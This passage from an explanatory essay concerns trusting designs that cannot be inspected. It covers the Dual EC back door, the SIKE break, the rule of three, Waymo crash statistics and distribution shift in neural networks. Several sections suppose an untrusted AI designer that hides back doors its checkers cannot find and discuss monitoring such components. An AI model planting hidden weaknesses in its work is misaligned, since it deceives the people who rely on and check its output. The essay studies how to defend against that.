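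Statistical tests of the output cannot reveal whether anyone knows d, because the sequence is the same either way. The tests did find other problems. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the numbers were not quite random, and two Dutch-based researchers strengthened the result in May. NIST still standardised Dual EC, which was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

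Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. Their discovery fits Christiano's argument, because other cryptographers could confirm the algebra almost at once. But the algebra proved only that somebody could know d. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone did, and left Dual EC in the standard.

Emails that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce show that NIST had an earlier warning. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key, the kind of secret that opens the back door. Johnson wrote that Q could have been generated more safely, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and did not allow Johnson to discuss it publicly. NIST later let users generate their own points, but they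 could get government certification only if they used the NSA's points.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that secret NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the generator. Three months later Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the preferred generator in its software. NIST (2014) then removed Dual EC from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015) describes the final version, which NIST published in June 2015.

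Researchers also showed that the back door works in practice. They did not know d for the original points, so in 2014 they replaced P and Q in several commercial programs with points whose secret number they did know. With 16 processors, they could recover the generator's secret state in under three seconds for one of RSA's programs and in about an hour for another. This confirmed what someone who knew d could do, but did not show that the NSA had kept it. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) that nobody outside the agency had ever been able to determine how it generated Q. The leaked memos and the emails make an innocent explanation hard to believe, but no test of the generator could have supplied that evidence.

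Someone later took over the weakness. The network company Juniper had built Dual EC into its security devices, with its own value of Q, and in December 2015 it announced finding unauthorised code. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that the intruder had made the encrypted traffic readable just by replacing a few constants. Juniper had said that a second random-number generator protected its customers from problems with Dual EC, but a programming error kept that generator from ever running in the normal configuration.

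### Constants with a public derivation and open competitions

DES and Dual EC looked alike to an outsider because each was a public method with unexplained numbers and a connection to the NSA, and each worked in ordinary use. Cryptographers could not rely on better tests to tell such cases apart, so they came to expect more from designers.

Cryptographers now prefer constants that come from a simple public rule. SHA-256, a widely used way to make digital fingerprints of files, takes its starting values from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. The NSA designed SHA-256 too, but anyone can recalculate the values, and it would be hard to hide a trap door in numbers like the square root of two. If a similar rule had produced Q, even the designer would have had no practical way to learn d. This is a version of Christiano's advice to send back whatever one cannot check, and the constants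 it yields work just as well.

A public rule still leaves the designer some freedom. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) considers a designer who knows of a weakness in some elliptic curves that nobody else has discovered. Suppose one curve in a million is weak. If producing a curve takes six decisions, such as which famous number to start from, and each has ten reasonable options, there are a million possible rules. The designer can try them until one gives a weak curve and present that rule as the natural choice. The work this takes depends on which rules the public will accept, so it helps to agree on a narrow set before anyone proposes a curve.

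Open competitions make it harder for a single designer to control the outcome. Entrants have to explain their choices, and their rivals have a strong incentive to look for faults. NIST chose the successor to DES this way between 1997 and 2000. Teams from several countries submitted 15 designs and tried to break one another's, and two Belgian cryptographers designed the winner. Communications of the ACM reports that NIST accepted 69 of 82 submissions into the first round of a later competition to find methods that would withstand quantum computers.

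A cipher from an untrusted AI system could go through the same process. Other products are less suited to it. Anyone can attack a cipher on their own computer without hurting anybody, but researchers looking for a hidden harm in a drug eventually have to give it to people.

### SIKE and the limits of public attack

Cryptographers begin to trust a design after it has survived years of attack, but SIKE shows that such a record can mislead. SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying scheme in 2011. About ten years later, the cryptographer Craig Costello made "A decade unscathed" the first of ten points in *The Case for SIKE*.

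In July 2022 SIKE reached the fourth round of NIST's competition. On 22 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven told the SIKE team that they had broken it, and they published the attack eight days later. Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) reported that their program took less than five minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. The table gives the times for breaking the full versions of SIKE on a single processor core, taken from Castryck and Decru's *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*.

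| Version | Intended security level | Time to find the secret key |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | about 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | about 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | about 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 (the highest) | about 3 hours 15 minutes |

SIKE's users had to publish extra points on their elliptic curves so that both sides would arrive at the same key. The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to work out the key from those points. There had been some warning, because other researchers had already used the extra points to attack variants of the scheme, though not SIKE itself. In StatNano (2022), the mathematician Steven Galbraith says that people had been right to worry about undiscovered attacks.

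SIKE's designers had published everything, and there is no sign that any of them knew about the weakness. But a designer who had already connected the scheme to Kani's theorem could have proposed it as a back door, and it would have survived the same ten years of attack. This is close to what Yudkowsky fears from an AI that knows more than the people who check its work. Surviving attack is good evidence that a design lacks the weaknesses its attackers knew how to look for, but much weaker evidence that it lacks those that a designer with better mathematics could have hidden.

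Still, outsiders found the flaw before NIST had made SIKE a standard. NIST dropped SIKE, and the developers' web page, Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE*, now warns people not to use it.

Engineers had also used hybrid systems, a precaution that Costello recommended. In a hybrid, two computers agree on one key with the new method and another with an established one, then combine them, so an attacker has to break both methods. Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE this way on real web traffic in 2019, so the 2022 attack alone could not expose the messages. A hybrid provides this protection only if the two methods don't share a weakness.

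## How much failure-free use a claim of safety needs

The cryptographic scheme SIKE survived ten years of attack before two cryptographers with a new idea broke it, and nobody could have calculated beforehand how much evidence of security those ten years provided. Accidental faults are easier to reason about. If a product fails at random and people keep using it in much the same way, a short calculation gives the amount of failure-free use needed to claim that its failure rate is below a chosen level.

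### The rule of three

Suppose a car maker wants to show that one of the unexplained amplifiers fails on no more than one start in 1,000. Engineers start it n times and it works every time. Let p be the true chance of failure on each start. If the starts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances on the next, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, engineers rule out every value of p that would have given a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

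p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 starts without a failure, the engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the amplifier fails on no more than one start in 1,000. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so they would need about 4,600 starts.

The 95 percent describes how reliably the test catches bad amplifiers, though people often misread it as the chance that the amplifier is good enough. An amplifier that fails slightly more often than once in 1,000 starts still has almost a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 starts without a failure. If a search program produced 1,000 designs that were all this bad, about 50 would pass, and every design the car maker approved would be bad.

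The rule also assumes that the starts in the test resemble the starts in use, that nobody changes the amplifier along the way, and that the engineers notice every failure.

### One failure in a billion hours

Failures that could bring down an airliner are usually required to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini, who questioned in 1993 whether anyone could show that software met such targets, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and every aircraft carries many such systems.

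The rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as to separate uses. The table shows the failure-free time that three targets require at 95 percent confidence, and how long 10,000 units running day and night would take to accumulate it. The last column shows how much longer the test must be if one failure occurs.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 10,000 units | Time with 10,000 units and one failure |
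|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 18 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 12.5 days | 20 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 34 years | 54 years |

A million units would reach 3 billion hours in about four months, but they would all be in service before anyone knew they were safe enough. That may be acceptable for an amplifier in a phone. Latency is a problem in the first row, because no unit would have run for more than 18 minutes.

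### What one failure does to the calculation

The engineers can still make a claim if the amplifier fails once during the test. They now look for the largest p that would have given at most one failure 5 percent of the time. One failure could have come on any of the n starts, so

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For small p, the solution is p ≈ 4.7/n. A test with one failure therefore has to be about 58 percent longer than one with no failures to support the same claim, or about 4,740 starts instead of 3,000. With two failures, the solution is p ≈ 6.3/n.

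The engineers have to choose the length of the test in advance. If they plan 3,000 starts, see a failure and then extend the test to 4,740, a bad amplifier gets a second chance to pass. The chance that an amplifier with a failure rate of one in 1,000 passes rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent, and it rises more with each further extension.

They will probably also want to repair whatever caused the failure. The amplifier is then a different product, and its earlier record applies only if the repair did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair.

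Repairs also bring smaller and smaller improvements, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control program that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testing would miss most of those faults, and a system with thousands of them could still fail every year.

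### How long a clean record can be expected to continue

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Someone about to rely on a machine may want a more direct answer to how likely it is to keep working for as long as they need it. Littlewood and Strigini answered this question with Bayesian statistics, which updates a starting belief as evidence comes in. The car maker did the same when judging whether the radar controller hid a trigger.

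Let λ be the number of failures per hour. The chance that a machine runs for t0 hours without failing is e^(−λ × t0). Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer who has no idea what λ is and gives every value equal weight. After t0 failure-free hours, this observer gives more weight to the low values, because they make the clean record more likely. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over all values of λ, with these new weights, gives

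chance of surviving a further t hours = t0 / (t + t0)

A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It has a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000 hours and about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion more hours, an observer would first have to see a billion hours without a failure.

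Littlewood and Strigini admit that this observer is unrealistic, since nobody thinks a new flight computer is as likely to fail a thousand times an hour as once a year. So they worked out what a more reasonable observer would have to believe before testing. Suppose a machine must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. In one of their examples, an observer who gives the machine a 50 percent chance of reaching a million hours after the test must have given it a 46 percent chance before, so the perfect test result added only about four percentage points.

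Littlewood and Strigini concluded that claims of extreme reliability rest mostly on prior belief, which therefore needs a scientific basis. A company's record with earlier products can supply some of that basis, but they thought that even this record and a long failure-free test together would fall well short of what an airliner requires. The aviation software standard DO-178B dealt with this difficulty by requiring good engineering practice instead of setting a numerical limit for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini considered such practice insufficient evidence that the software would meet the reliability target.

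British nuclear inspectors advised in their guidelines that nobody should assume safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it has to act. A plant that needs more protection must get it from a separate safety system. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and engineers can run that many.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that its basic message still held. Requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a target 100 times as strict as the one for the Sizewell B plant. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more use than anyone could observe. But the value of a simulated test depends on the simulator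 and the program that decides whether each response was right, so doubts about those two now limited what people could claim.

Littlewood and Strigini also corrected other engineers who had cited their 1993 paper as proof that nobody could ever show software to be more reliable than some fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The paper set no such limit, because what people can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can practically collect. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on stating how confident someone is in a claim as well as the claim itself. They would also treat good design practice as evidence that a system may have no faults at all, which is different from evidence of a particular failure rate.

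### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars made these calculations a practical matter. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 American drivers had caused or suffered 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need

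3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years.

A clean record of this length would still leave the actual death rate anywhere from the human rate down to almost zero. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. The number of random events such as crashes varies from one sample to another by roughly its square root, so with x deaths the relative margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96/√x. For this to equal 0.2, x has to be 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles.

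Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a claim about injuries can be tested in far fewer miles. Driverless cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that they match the human injury rate, and 161 million miles to show a 20 percent improvement.

Kalra and Paddock called even these distances optimistic, because calculating them meant treating the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. The rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars protected occupants better in crashes. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

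At that time, Google's 55 test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and was adding more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months instead of 12.5 years, but 8.8 billion miles would still take 42 years.

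### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table shows crashes per million miles for all its cities combined.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
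| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Death alone | Not reported separately | — | Too few miles to tell |

The injury results rest on about 180 Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had more than 1,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The comparison covers all crashes in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

Most of this analysis comes from the company itself, but outsiders have checked much of it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, presented the method in a peer-reviewed journal and covered the first 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types for all driverless companies with the mix for human drivers. This comparison cannot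 show how often the cars crash, but the types that made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers were consistent with Kusano and colleagues' results.

The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers read the crash reports that driverless car companies must send to the federal government, and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 percent of 736 crashes to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same reduction as in the company's own figures.

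The reduction in police-reportable crashes of all kinds was 68 percent. It ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because the rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

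Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. An empty taxi has fewer people to injure, so this probably makes the injury figures look somewhat better. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

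The figures also combine every version of Waymo's software and hardware, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few to judge each one. They are convincing evidence that the service has caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the same streets, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today, which has driven only some of those miles. They leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

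### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and the rule of three explains why. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would therefore fall just short of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. With one death, it could claim only that its rate was below about 1.7 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the human average.

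This calculation leaves out other evidence. Waymo's percentages imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers. If the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, Waymo has also prevented most deaths. Waymo's engineers have also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash that the driver it replaced had started and 82 percent of those that another driver had started.

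Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but this conclusion uses serious injuries as a proxy for deaths, much as doctors used extra heartbeats before the CAST trial. Serious injuries are much more closely linked to deaths than extra heartbeats were, since the same kinds of collision cause both. The conclusion could still be wrong if driverless cars had a rare fault of their own that usually killed someone.

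Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as one new danger. An attack or a faulty software update could make thousands of cars fail on the same day, which would break the rule of three's assumption that failures are independent. For this kind of failure, the whole fleet is closer to a single car that has run for a few years, so hundreds of millions of miles without such a failure give much less assurance than they do about ordinary crashes.

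### Conservative Bayesian inference

Claims of very low failure rates depend so much on prior belief that engineers need a disciplined way to state that belief. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend all of those probabilities, and when failures are rare, the details they have to invent can determine the answer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Lorenzo Strigini helped develop. It requires much less input from engineers. They first state a goal, such as a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and how confident they are before any road testing that the car meets it. They also state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, since even a perfect driver can have a tyre burst. Many sets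 of beliefs would fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the engineers want to be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If nobody has died in the test, the least favourable case has only two possibilities: the car exactly meets the goal, with a death rate of g per mile, or it is just worse than the human rate, h. A car in the second group is the hardest kind of unacceptable car to detect. After n miles without a death,

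final odds = starting odds × e^((h − g) × n)

where the odds compare the chance that the car is acceptable with the chance that it is not. Engineers who start with 90 percent confidence have odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to make the odds about 2.1 times as high. It takes 69 million miles to do this. Over that distance a car that is 100 times safer than human drivers would almost certainly kill nobody, while a car at the human rate would have a 47 percent chance of killing nobody.

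The table applies the method to different starting levels of confidence. The calculations use Zhao and colleagues' assumption that no car can have a death rate below one per 10^15 miles.

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
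| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| None stated (rule of three and its one-failure version) | 275 million | 435 million |

The engineers need only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance if their prior confidence is strong, but much more than the full distance if it is weak, so the method can also make approval harder. It never lets them claim a death rate lower than their original goal, however far the car drives without a death.

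The last column shows how much more testing this method requires after a fatal crash when the case for safety relies on a prior belief. A company whose car has killed someone may blame bad luck and ask for more testing. The engineers who needed 69 million miles would then need a total of 1.56 billion. The total rises this much because the least favourable case is now one in which a good car is so close to perfect that it would hardly ever kill anybody, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not good. The result also depends heavily on the assumed physical limit. If the engineers could show that no car does better than one death in 10^12 miles, the total would fall to about 920 million.

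Engineers who started out 95 percent confident would need no road tests, because they would already have reached the level they wanted. A company could therefore save years of testing by overstating its starting confidence, so someone outside the company has to be able to check where the number came from.

### Justifying prior confidence in an unexplained design

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the number on past systems. Among similar systems that had passed the same checks, engineers would find the fraction that later turned out to have no safety faults, then reduce it to allow for gaps in the data. This is sensible, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such records. For instance, people did not know how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

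An unexplained design makes the problem harder because nobody can inspect the reasoning behind the amplifier's metal pattern. If the pattern is unlike any earlier one, there are also few similar systems to compare it with. The designer's success with other patterns is evidence only to the extent that it applies to the new one. If the designer might be working against its users, its assurances add no evidence that the amplifier is safe.

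The most promising solution is to get the confidence from a part that people understand. Zhao and colleagues point out that driverless cars usually combine machine learning with a simple safety system that can stop the car when something goes wrong. Engineers can check that system by conventional methods and then base their confidence in the whole car largely on it.

The car maker could do the same with the radar. A small monitoring circuit could send a known signal through the amplifier many times a second and make the car slow down whenever the result was wrong. Suppose the amplifier fails once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses one failure in 10,000. If the two are independent,

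1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

so an undetected failure occurs once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, the engineers could support the first number with 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 amplifiers would accumulate in about four months. They could support the second by creating 30,000 faults on purpose and confirming that the monitor catches every one. Testing the complete radar as a single unit would have taken 3 billion hours.

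The calculation depends on two assumptions that these tests do not check. The deliberate faults have to resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows how the amplifier might fail. The monitor must also be no more likely to fail when the amplifier fails than at other times. A voltage surge that damaged both would make the multiplication invalid, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping a safety monitor as separate as possible from the system it watches.

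A monitor also needs a safe response when it detects a fault. A car can slow down and stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so it would need a second radar or another way to fly without the first. Doctors can sometimes monitor a drug similarly, for example by measuring lithium in a patient's blood, but only for harms they already know to look for and can still reverse.

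## Whether past success carries over to new conditions and new designs

The rule of three applies only to use that resembles the test, but companies usually hope to apply a good record more widely. A car maker that has tested an amplifier in Arizona will want to sell it in Norway. If the first ten amplifiers designed by a search program worked, the company will be tempted to test the eleventh less thoroughly. When the program's developers release a new version, the company will want to count the old version's successes as evidence for the new one.

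### New conditions for the same product

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, point out that trusting a neural network's test score takes two steps. The developers hold back some of their data, test the finished network on it, and infer that the network will be right about as often on more data of the same kind. The user then has to judge whether data from a particular hospital or road will be of that kind. Statistical theory supports the developers' inference, but the user's judgement is a prediction about the world, and the test score no longer applies if that prediction is wrong.

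Even a small amount of unfamiliar use can matter. Let f be the failure rate in tested conditions, g the rate in untested ones, and q the share of use that takes place in untested ones. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − q) × f + q × g

Suppose an amplifier fails on one start in 1,000 at the temperatures the engineers tested. If 1 percent of starts happen in colder weather, and a fifth of those fail, the overall failure rate is about three in 1,000. Cold starts cause about two thirds of those failures, and a longer test at the original temperatures would not reveal them.

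### Duede's argument against relying on past accuracy

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, but not on the basis of past accuracy alone. The overall record of deep learning does not help, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have trained and discarded. Even a complete count would be poor evidence about any particular network.

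Even the record of one particular network is a limited guide, because networks that are equally accurate in tests can behave very differently in use. Some data are also fat-tailed, which means that extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve. A doctor who has measured 10,000 adults will almost certainly not find anyone twice as tall as the tallest of them among the next 10,000. But if the chance that a flood is larger than x falls only as 1/x², there is a 20 percent chance that the largest of the next 10,000 floods will be more than twice as large as the largest of the first 10,000. A network that predicted all the earlier floods well would have no record of predicting one that large.

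Opacity makes both problems harder to fix. People can examine the assumptions behind ordinary equations for river flow and work out when those assumptions stop holding, but nobody can do this with a network's weights. As a result, people cannot tell which of several equally accurate networks to reject or where the one they keep will fail.

### Fifty networks with the same test score

Duede's evidence that equally accurate networks diverge comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). They call a training method underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test.

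One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, in which an infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. In the early weeks, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

This comes to 0.2 both when β is 0.6 and D is 2.5 and when β is 0.3 and D is 10. Both versions fit the early weeks equally well, so counting the early infections more carefully would not help anyone choose between them. But by the model's equations, about 6 percent of the population will be ill at the peak in the first version and about 30 percent in the second.

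D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. The researchers tested each copy on ordinary photographs and on heavily altered versions of them.

| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
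|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The drop in average accuracy is a common effect of distribution shift. More surprisingly, copies with almost identical scores on ordinary photographs differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The two scores were not clearly correlated, so choosing the copy that did best on ordinary photographs would not have helped to find the best one for pixelated photographs. These networks are now old, and a larger one in the same study was much more accurate, scoring 55.5 percent on pixelated photographs. Its copies still varied about nine times as much on those as on ordinary ones.

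The researchers found a similar pattern in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten versions did about equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A hospital with that camera could not have told from the standard score whether it was getting one of the versions that worked better on its pictures.

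Comparing several retrained copies of a network is an easy way to find some mistakes, because where the copies disagree, at least one must be wrong. It does not catch mistakes they all share. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining it on the same pictures would probably have produced more networks that relied on the ink.

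### Instruments and experts

People rely on many things they cannot explain, so Duede asks whether a network is like a scientific instrument or a human expert. Galileo improved the telescope although nobody at the time had an adequate theory of how its lenses worked. Astronomers could still be justified in using telescopes, because a physical process connected what they saw to the sky, and tests had shown when that process was reliable. Duede argues that a network lacks such a connection because its output comes from a mathematical function. A computer simulation is also mathematical, but its users know which principles its equations express and when those principles apply.

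Experts can give reasons for their claims. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but this is reasonable only if somebody has a proof that others can check. Nobody can check a neural network's reasons for its answers, even if it has them. Current tools only estimate how its answer would change if the input changed slightly. Duede concludes that relying on networks requires a new kind of justification, which experiments on the networks may eventually provide.

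This argument applies less to many AI-designed products. The Princeton amplifier is a physical instrument in Duede's sense, even though a network helped find its layout. If its output changes smoothly with temperature, measurements at 20 and 40 degrees are good evidence of its output at 30. But Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that digital systems do not respond smoothly to their inputs, so they tend to fail on particular combinations of events. Duede's argument is therefore strongest for a network that steers a car or reads a scan.

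### AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar molecules

AlphaFold 3, a successor to the protein program AlphaFold 2, also predicts how small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested it and three similar programs on 2,600 structures released after the programs' training cutoff. A prediction counted as a success if it placed the small molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its true position and got its contacts with the protein nearly right. For each structure, the researchers also found the most similar one in the training data, based on both the pocket in the protein and the way the molecule sat in it.

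All four programs succeeded more often when the training data contained something similar. A conventional physics-based program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases when the researchers gave it the correct shape of the protein, so the unfamiliar cases were not harder in themselves. On the most familiar cases, copying the molecule's position from the most similar training example worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

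An average score can hide this weakness. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87 percent of the structures in PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark, scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to the training data. *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* gives AlphaFold 3's success rate as up to 80.5 percent on PoseBusters but only 47.2 percent on 36 structures of proteins with lipids, or fatty molecules. None of these 36 structures were in the training data of any program tested. With so few structures, the true rate could be from about 32 to 63 percent. Lipids may also be difficult for other reasons.

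In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for a single coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 correctly placed about 70 percent of 489 molecules whose structures with the protein were unpublished. Its accuracy was not meaningfully related to how similar a molecule's chemical structure was to the closest match in the training data.

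The two results may be compatible. The protein was familiar, since up to 326 structures of it with other molecules were public before the programs' cutoff dates. Škrinjar and colleagues also found that molecules with different chemical structures can sit in a pocket in much the same way, so a molecule that looks new to a chemist may not pose a new problem for the program. AlphaFold 3 did badly when the protein took an unusual shape, correctly predicting only 4 of 19 cases of one rearrangement and none of 20 cases of another. Its record therefore seems to carry over to new molecules in a well-studied protein, but not to new shapes of that protein.

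A small amount of testing in the new conditions can also help. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) describes programs that estimate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. They did worse on unfamiliar proteins, but even limited data on a new protein narrowed the gap.

### Claiming a record only for stated conditions

A reliabilist can accept these findings and reply that nobody should have claimed a general record. Beisbart thinks it fair to believe AlphaFold 2's next prediction, which is reasonable if the next protein resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini likewise treat a program's reliability as specific to its environment, and note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. On this view, the retinal system's record would name the types of camera used in the test, so a hospital with another type would know that the record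 did not cover its cameras.

This is good practice, but somebody still has to decide which conditions to name. Camera type is an obvious one once researchers have found that it matters. For the amplifier, engineers would name temperature and voltage, but they might not think of the plastic casing around the chip, which could also affect how an unusual metal pattern handles radio waves. Even a partial explanation of the design would help, because it could show which conditions matter. Naming conditions also does little about fat tails, since an unprecedented flood may happen on the same river as the earlier ones.

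Spelda and Stritecky doubt that anyone can prove that future conditions will resemble past ones without arguing in a circle, because the evidence for this also comes from the past. They turn to a weaker guarantee from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Someone with m ways of making a prediction combines them, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. After n predictions, the combination's success rate is lower than that of the best single method by at most

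1.78 × √(ln m / n)

This is about 8.5 percentage points for ten methods and 1,000 predictions. The guarantee holds however much conditions change, but the best available method may be poor. The user also has to find out how well every method did after each prediction. A weather forecaster learns this the next day, while a car maker may wait years to learn which amplifiers will last.

### From one design to the next

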